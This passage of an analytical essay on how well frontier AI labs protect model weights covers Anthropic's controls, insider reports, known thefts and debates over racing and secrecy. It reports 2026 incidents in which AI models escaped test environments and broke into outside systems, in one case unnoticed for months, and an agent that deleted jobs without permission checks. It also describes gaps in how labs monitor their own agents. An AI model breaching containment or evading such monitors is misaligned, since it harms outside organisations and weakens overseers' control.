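The appendix lists ten controls, including familiar ones such as two-party approval and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic also makes people with privileged cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour, and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. These two checks make a stolen password less useful, because a thief would soon have to log in again, and from an approved location.

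Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not indicate which six controls they apply to. It has a good reason, because a list of exceptions would show an attacker where to start. But the redactions mean that outside readers can confirm only that Anthropic has sensible kinds of control. They can't tell, for example, whether the two-party rule covers every copy of the weights or exempts some group of engineers.

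An independent reviewer with the unredacted text could judge this better. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of the report but had not done so.

#### Why Anthropic expects theft to become more likely

Anthropic thinks its weights will become harder to protect, for three reasons set out on rud.is. The company keeps adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others. Its models are improving faster than its defences, which attracts more sophisticated attackers. It is also making distillation and anonymous use harder, so stealing the weights becomes a relatively more attractive way to get an unrestricted model.

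The third reason applies especially to models that Anthropic hasn't released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Staff use it heavily for coding and generating data, and Anthropic has no plans to release it. A competitor can't distil a model it can't access, so a thief who wants Model 2 has to break in or recruit an insider.

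thezvi writes that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticises Anthropic for protecting it only to the ASL-3 standard. A lab that withholds a model because it is too capable gets little benefit from its caution if a state can copy the file anyway. Anthropic did not give this as its reason, however. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

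### What insiders told Gladstone AI

People who work at the labs can see some of what RAND could not. Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs before publicising its findings in June 2024. The Washington Times (2024) summed up some top labs' protection against espionage as "pitiful". Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say* (2024) reports that Gladstone also found cavalier attitudes to safety among people who work in AI. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said security professionals would be very worried if they saw how the labs worked.

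Gladstone's 2025 report, on which Arnold relied, is more specific. It claims that a cheap attack can paralyse a data centre. Unlike a general statement that a lab is careless, this claim could be tested by engineers with access to a data centre.

Both sets of findings come largely from people Gladstone does not name. Employees who criticise their employer's security have good reason to stay anonymous, but readers can't tell how many of them worked in security or whether several of the worst accounts came from the same company. Worried employees may also have been more willing to talk than satisfied ones. Gladstone also has some interest in the outcome, because an adviser on AI risks gets more work when clients take those risks seriously.

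RAND judged in May 2024 that none of its priority measures for protecting model weights was yet widely used, which gives some independent support to what Gladstone's insiders said.

The 2024 findings are a poor guide to late 2026, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their security since then. If both are now near SL3, they have improved a good deal. The models they have to protect would also be far more dangerous now if stolen.

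### Known thefts and intrusions

Few thefts are publicly known despite these reported weaknesses, and most of them involved something other than the weights of a leading closed model.

| Case | Who was responsible | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Someone who leaked the first Llama model | Weights that Meta was already giving to almost anyone who asked |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An outside intruder | Discussions of the company's technology on an internal forum |
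| Google | Linwei Ding, an engineer at the company | AI code, but no known weights |
| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of a customer | The weights of the Miqu model |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Contractors at outside data-labelling firms | Use of Mythos Preview, without the weights |

Ding, the convicted engineer whose case Aschenbrenner described, is the clearest example of insider theft from a frontier lab. His case also shows that strong security against hackers does not stop employees from copying text they are allowed to read.

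The Anthropic case falls between theft and misuse. According to rud.is, the contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key, and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic blocked the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It said they had not reached any weights or customer data. thezvi would worry most that someone had used the key for distillation. Limiting who can copy the weights would not have helped, because the contractors used the model through an ordinary interface that they should not have been able to access.

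None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier lab's best closed model, which fits Alper's remark that few malicious thefts of model weights are known.

#### What a quiet record can show

The short list of known incidents is weak evidence that the labs are safe, because the public hears about a theft only if somebody notices and discloses it. OpenAI, for example, did not tell the public about the 2023 intrusion.

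The lack of public reports of thefts by states is weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs notice 30 percent of such thefts and make 30 percent of those public. Then 91 percent would never become public. Someone who first thought there was an even chance that a state had stolen a particular model would lower that estimate only to about 48 percent after hearing of no theft.

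Thefts by criminals are more likely to come to light, because criminals usually want to sell or use what they steal. If eight in ten such thefts became known, the same lack of reports would reduce a 50 percent chance that criminals had stolen a model to about 17 percent. The record therefore gives some reason to believe that criminals have not taken the best models, but almost none to believe that states have not. This is consistent with the SL3 rating, but it may also be that few criminals have tried, since they would need a lot of expensive hardware to run such a model.

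The absence of reported thefts doesn't show whether China has stolen from the labs. Andreessen assumed that China was already copying everything, but he would expect the same absence of reports as someone who thought China had stolen nothing. The speed of Chinese progress is weak evidence either way, since it has several possible explanations besides theft.

Better detection would make the record more informative. If labs noticed nine in ten thefts by states and promptly reported every one they noticed, someone who had thought such a theft as likely as not would, after seeing no report, put the chance at about 9 percent. The events of 2026 suggest that labs are far from detecting and reporting thefts this reliably.

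### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents show how well the labs contained a capable attacker inside their own test environments, and how quickly they noticed when containment failed. Nobody stole weights, so the incidents do not directly measure how well the labs guard them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that models at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. RAND's independent layers of defence are meant to contain such failures. A human intruder with the same flaw could have crossed the same barrier, though a lab would not normally keep its weights in a test environment.

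#### Months without noticing

Anthropic's models did not need to exploit an unknown flaw, because an outside partner had left an internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic's delay in finding the break-ins is more worrying for security. It began its first search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and that search found three.

That search missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which Anthropic had therefore failed to notice for about seven months. The Office of Rep. Casar had complained about a delay of roughly three months, counting from what then seemed to be the earliest case.

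Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar severity. This is reassuring for the period covered, but it also shows that Anthropic already had the evidence and did not look at it until it had a reason to.

A spy would be harder to find, because each of these break-ins left a transcript in which the model recorded what it was doing, while a human thief would try to leave no record. But a lab watches the servers that hold its weights more closely than an outside partner's tests, so a slow response to a break-in during those tests does not prove that the lab would respond as slowly to one on its servers.

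#### How much of its own models' work does Anthropic watch?

Anthropic also monitors what its models do inside the company. According to its August report, automated monitors scan all activity in some categories, but only 0.2 percent of certain other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. rud.is points out that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating fell into that second category.

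If the monitors choose each request at random, they have about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one request from a task of 100, and a 50 percent chance for a task of about 350. They must then recognise that the request is suspicious. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. thezvi notes that it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

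According to rud.is, Anthropic concedes that the system does not cover all use of agents and is easy to switch off. It described these weaknesses only in the unredacted report. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. thezvi adds that Anthropic already knew of more severe ones.

An accident at Anthropic illustrates these gaps. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging set an agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started others without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own work, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked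 the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover everyone who uses such clusters.

An agent that quietly copied something would not have drawn attention in this way. A human insider could also exploit the same gap, using an unmonitored agent to search for files or try out ways of moving them. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Andrew Jones of the company Adaptive Security recommends limiting what internal agents can reach and logging what they do. Anthropic had done neither for this employee's agents.

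#### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic's report also describes a failure that did not involve theft but bears on the reliability of its controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to Claude without the filters, according to rud.is. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught, so there were no warnings to investigate.

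Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it had believed for eleven months that the safeguard was working. A lab can make the same mistake with a control on its weights, for example by exempting an internal account from an approval rule and forgetting about it. An assessor can therefore learn only so much from a list of ten controls, and has good reason to test whether they work.

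#### Who discloses their failures?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further incident on 4 August. In its tests, Mythos 5 and, less often, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and was running it without its cyber safeguards, so the incident is better evidence about the models than about security at either company. Still, labs have to plan for a model that takes actions nobody asked for. Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as its own four incidents revealed.

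Much of this detail comes from Anthropic because it published more than it had to. thezvi finds several of the failures alarming but welcomes the disclosure, and thinks the rate of mistakes is no worse than he would have expected. A lab that published nothing would have a cleaner public record, even if it were less secure. The number of known incidents is therefore a bad way to compare Anthropic with Google, Meta or xAI. Judging labs by that number also gives them a reason to disclose less.

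## What speaks against stronger security?

Some people think that protecting AI labs against states is hopeless or too expensive, that it would speed up the race to build AI, or that it would give a few people too much power. Others think it hardly matters, because competitors catch up within months anyway.

### Can a lab afford to keep out a state?

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that labs can't protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he rejects this view but calls it reasonable and makes a good case for it.

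An attacker can choose among many ways in and needs to succeed only once. States also have enormous budgets. Iran heavily secured its uranium enrichment site at Natanz, yet Israel and the United States sabotaged it with Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly cost about $1 billion to deploy. An AI lab uses constantly changing software and hardware from many suppliers, and its employees may object even to using a company phone.

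The main drawback of stronger security is that it slows research. If fewer employees have access to a model, fewer can help improve it, and if teams can't talk to each other, fewer people work on each problem. Brundage thought in 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that slowed its research by half would fall behind, and annoyed researchers might leave for a competitor. He says most measures would slow research far less than that, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5, the highest level of protection, could take five years of research and development.

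A lab that acts alone takes on all of these burdens, while the public benefit depends on what its competitors do. Suppose three labs have equally good models and a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing each one's model. The state then has an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one. If one lab cuts its own risk to 10 percent, the overall chance falls only to 77.5 percent. If all three do so, it falls to about 27 percent. The first lab to act gives up speed for a small public benefit, which its competitors share without giving up anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have promised to protect weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments at all.

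Brundage discussed incentives of this kind, and how policymakers could strengthen them, with Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, in The AI Policy Podcast's *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf* (2025). They also discussed "AI security doomerism".

In answer to the doomers, Brundage would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets and concentrate on the weights of the most capable models, which are easier to guard. He points out that companies routinely protect the cryptographic keys behind secure websites, even though billions of people rely on those keys every day and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The comparison is imperfect, because a key is tiny and a model has to run on thousands of chips, but it shows that a secret can be well guarded while in constant use.

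He also thinks it is enough for theft to cost much more than making a similar model, even if theft remains possible. If an attack costs $1 billion and succeeds one time in four, a thief needs four attempts on average, or $4 billion. Someone who could train an equally good model for $2 billion would do better to do that. The higher cost of theft won't discourage a state that can't get enough chips at any price to train the model.

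The cost of security can also fall. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for work that every lab can use, especially confidential computing and free software that lets employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Labs could then adopt good protection without inventing it themselves. A lab could still refuse to use these tools, so the example of the three labs is still a reason for a common requirement.

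### Would better security make countries race harder?

Other critics accept that security can work but worry about the consequences. *Hot Take*, a forum post subtitled "Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse", argues that if theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else, which would give companies and countries a strong reason to race. It contrasts this with the opposite extreme, in which anyone could steal any model, so nobody could profit from training one and few would invest.

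Suppose being first is worth 100 to a country if it keeps its lead, and nothing if a rival steals the model. If theft is 80 percent likely, the lead is worth 20 on average. If better security cuts that chance to 20 percent, the lead is worth 80. Suppose also that the country loses 50 by racing, counting the money it spends and the accidents it risks by hurrying. Racing is then worthwhile only with the better security, so in this example improving security starts a race.

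Some opponents of racing already rely on similar reasoning. Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models. She thinks this undermines the case for putting speed above all else, since a theft could quickly erase any lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) scores the outcomes of a race between two countries, and lowers the value of racing from 4 to 3 when the rival holds back, partly because it is uncertain whether labs can prevent cyberattacks. If labs became secure, these arguments against racing would be weaker.

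#### Adding the harm from stolen models

The example does not yet include what thieves do with a model. Suppose a race causes 40 units of harm to the rest of the world, and a stolen model causes either 50 or 100. The table gives the expected harm under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Theft 80% likely | Theft 20% likely | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen model does 50 of harm, and better security starts a race | 40 | 50 | Weak security |
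| A stolen model does 100 of harm, and better security starts a race | 80 | 60 | Strong security |
| A stolen model does 50 of harm, and countries race anyway | 80 | 50 | Strong security |
| A stolen model does 100 of harm, and nobody builds it if security is weak | 0 | 60 | Weak security |

In the first two rows, somebody builds the model even without a race, and the result changes when the harm from a stolen model exceeds about 67. *Hot Take* concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who mainly worries about misuse.

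The third row seems closest to the world of 2026, because companies are already racing despite poor security. *Hot Take* calls it puzzling that OpenAI could raise $40 billion when a state could almost certainly steal its models. The likely explanation is that a company keeps much of its business after a theft. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI does. If the victim of a theft keeps half the value of its lead, the lead in the example is worth 60 with weak security and 90 with strong security. Racing is worthwhile in both cases, so stronger security isn't what causes the race.

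The prospect of theft may discourage a race between countries, because a country that is behind has less reason to pay for its own race if it can steal the leader's model. Spying also shows it how far ahead the leader is, so it doesn't have to assume the worst. An actual theft, however, may intensify a race by turning the leader's comfortable advantage into a close contest. Gekker and colleagues warn that stolen weights could "exacerbate race dynamics" for this reason.

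#### What a formal model suggests

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of losing control of AI, and each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

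| What a one-year head start does to a lab's odds against a rival | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 months | 12% |
| Multiplies them by about 1.6 | 29 months | 49% |
| Multiplies them by about 2.5 (Gan's main case) | 18 months | 75% |
| Multiplies them by about 6 | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule sets the same pace for every lab | 69 months | 6% |

Gan doesn't model theft, but a head start is less valuable if a competitor can quickly copy the leader. More theft would therefore correspond to moving up the first four rows, and better security to moving down. This supports the objection, but the probabilities are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from another group's worked example and fitted the model to it. The model also considers only catastrophe from loss of control, so it leaves out the misuse that better security would prevent.

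Gan finds that if all labs published their findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Theft is a poor substitute for publication, because the thief learns from the victim but keeps its own work secret. A common rule slows the labs as much as immediate publication does, and lets them keep their weights secure.

#### Does weak security deter?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes another way weak security might help. It argues that states can fairly easily spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects, so a state that sought a monopoly would have to expect a rival to disable its project before it was finished. This could produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence without long treaty negotiations. The paper calls the idea MAIM, after MAD, the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear arms race.

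MAIM depends on rivals being able to damage a project, not on their being able to copy its weights. They could attack a data centre while it is under construction, and *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that they could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. A country could therefore protect its weights well and still have reason to fear sabotage. It would lose some of the benefit if its rivals could no longer find out what it was building. Leaving labs open to theft would also help criminal groups, which this kind of deterrence does not restrain.

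The racing objection applies mainly to protection against states. Getting a lab to SL3 would keep out most criminals but would do little to limit what China could steal, so it would not make a national lead much more valuable.

### Does talk of national security create the rivalry?

Aschenbrenner argues for secure labs as part of a contest with China. In *Situational Awareness* he expects superintelligence to be "utterly decisive in international military competition". His critics say this language helps create the contest. A Chinese official who reads that America must secretly build a decisive weapon has good reason to propose a Chinese one, and American officials can then point to the Chinese project as proof they were right.

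A government that sees a technology as a matter of national survival may also find it hard to slow down when it is ahead. The United States finished the atomic bomb after Germany's effort had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" although their country was ahead. Aschenbrenner wants America to have a lead long enough to pause for safety research, but these cases suggest that the government might not use its lead that way.

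Toner partly supports the critics. In 2025 she saw little evidence that China's leaders shared Silicon Valley's belief that AGI was imminent. She also objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line and a single winner. She expects an ongoing competition, and thinks treating it as winner-take-all makes risky decisions look obviously right.

But Chinese spying on American companies began long before Aschenbrenner's essay, and labs would still be worth stealing from even if they described their work in the mildest terms. Toner told Wiblin that in a 2015 agreement, China promised Barack Obama it would stop stealing trade secrets. The general view, she said, is that the theft stopped very briefly and started again within months.

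Labs can also improve their security without any of this language. Nevo worries mainly about misuse, and Bengio wants model weights guarded partly so that China and the United States can trust a treaty. A rule that two people must approve access to a model is no more threatening to Beijing than a similar rule at a bank. The critics' objection is stronger against Aschenbrenner's government project, with its military-style data centres, which a rival could easily see as a weapons programme, perhaps rightly.

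### Who gains power when labs become secret?

Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the US government to gain control of frontier AI one restriction at a time. Each restriction would respond to a real danger, such as theft, distillation or misuse, so most people would welcome it. Eventually, developers would need the government's permission to release a model, cloud companies to host one, and multinationals to send weights abroad. The government would often refuse, and its decisions would be hard to predict.

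Leicht is particularly worried about classified information. Once intelligence agencies decide in secret which models are dangerous, they can argue that only they know enough to make policy, and outsiders could not then correct them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have been less happy with an investigation by an ill-equipped and overconfident intelligence agency.

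Secrecy can also hide a danger from people inside a lab. An engineer who isn't allowed to know what another team is building can't warn anyone about it, and one who does know may be breaking the law by speaking publicly.

Leicht doesn't conclude that labs should remain insecure. He thinks the national security risks are real and that the case for government control is too good to oppose head-on, so he looks for ways to distribute the power:

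- Civilian agencies stay involved, so that AI policy doesn't pass entirely to the intelligence services.
- The law protects whistleblowers, including those who work on joint projects between labs and the government.
- Independent evaluators test models, and become good enough at it that the government has little reason to move the work into its own agencies.
- A body with the power to demand evidence, but not to regulate, investigates accidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes.
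- Congress passes a basic law soon, before officials settle the matter by themselves.

These remedies are compatible with secure weights, because outsiders don't need a copy of a model to learn that it failed a safety test. The conflict is harder to avoid for information about the defences, such as the caveats that Anthropic redacted. An evaluator allowed to read such material and say publicly whether it is satisfactory would solve part of this problem.

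Strict access rules also leave fewer people in control of a model, possibly only a chief executive. Security can limit that power if the rules apply to everyone. For example, requiring a chief executive to get a second person's approval before copying the weights or removing a safeguard makes it harder for one person to misuse the model.

#### Open models

Andreessen claims that open code is safer. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a similar case for open models, saying that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

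Toner is wary of trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all, because she thinks the effort would eventually fail and would require authoritarian surveillance. She would rather use the time before a capability becomes widely available to prepare, for example by building defences against biological weapons. She still wants the most advanced models to remain closed at first so that researchers have time to study them, and she calls model theft a critical vulnerability. Her plan therefore needs labs to be secure enough to allow time for this study and preparation.

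#### Foreign-born staff

Security measures can also make people suspicious of immigrants. Ben Horowitz's firm and two Republican senators have treated Chinese employees as a risk. Toner says that when her think tank began studying the question in 2019, people in Washington commonly assumed that skilled immigrants helped the economy but only harmed national security. Her colleagues found that immigrants also benefit security. Depending on the measure, immigrants make up between about 30 percent and well over half of the American high-tech workforce, and the ability to attract them gives the United States an advantage over countries with far larger populations.

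Brundage also argues that requiring everyone at a frontier lab to have a security clearance is not viable, because so many essential employees are not citizens. A lab that drove them away would lose the lead it was trying to protect.

His focus on weights makes this problem much smaller. If only ten people can copy a model, the lab can vet those ten carefully and apply the same rules to all of them, wherever they were born. Protecting algorithmic secrets would mean vetting and monitoring hundreds of researchers or more, including many immigrants. The objection is therefore strongest against Aschenbrenner's demand to protect the secrets as well.

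### Does it matter if rivals are only months behind?

If anyone can soon download a model as good as the one a thief would steal, stronger security only briefly delays the thief's access to those capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, have both estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag of open-weight models | Published |
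|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| AISI | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | By August 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's figure for this lag was down from a range of six to ten months. Distillation can also help a developer catch up. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would be worth much to a buyer if open models were only a couple of months behind.

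Criminals can already do serious damage with open models, without stealing one from a company like OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

The real gap may be larger than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's general figure of four months, the gap would be nearly eight. However, some private testers run open models through outside companies that may serve them in a degraded form, which would exaggerate the gap. Brundage adds that people overstate what distillation can do.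 He says that even if the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled an OpenAI model to make R1, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

A lag of a few months can also be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders, much like the "defenders' window" in the open letter of August 2026. In the Firefox case, a delay of even a few weeks could have let users install the fixes first. A short lag also makes security easier for a lab, because it only has to protect a model until open models catch up. At the slowest rate calculated earlier for a limited connection, copying a 2-terabyte model would take 185 days. By then, if the general lag stayed at four months, open models would on average have matched a model that was new when the copying began.

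This reasoning is weaker for models that a lab hasn't released. Banerjee makes an exception for them, particularly if they speed up AI research. The published lags don't include the time a lab keeps a model private. If a lab uses a model internally for five months before release, and open models take another four to match it, someone who steals it on the first day gains nine months. If the model makes research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, the thief could use those months to overtake the lab.

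The objection that open models soon match whatever a lab builds also weakens the argument that security encourages racing. If they do catch up that quickly, keeping out thieves can't add much to the value of the lab's lead. If the lead is instead valuable enough to start a race, thieves presumably have good reason to steal it.

Brundage imagines labs adjusting the balance between security and convenience for each model. A lab could then apply its strictest rules to unreleased models that speed up research, and relax them once anyone can download a comparable model.
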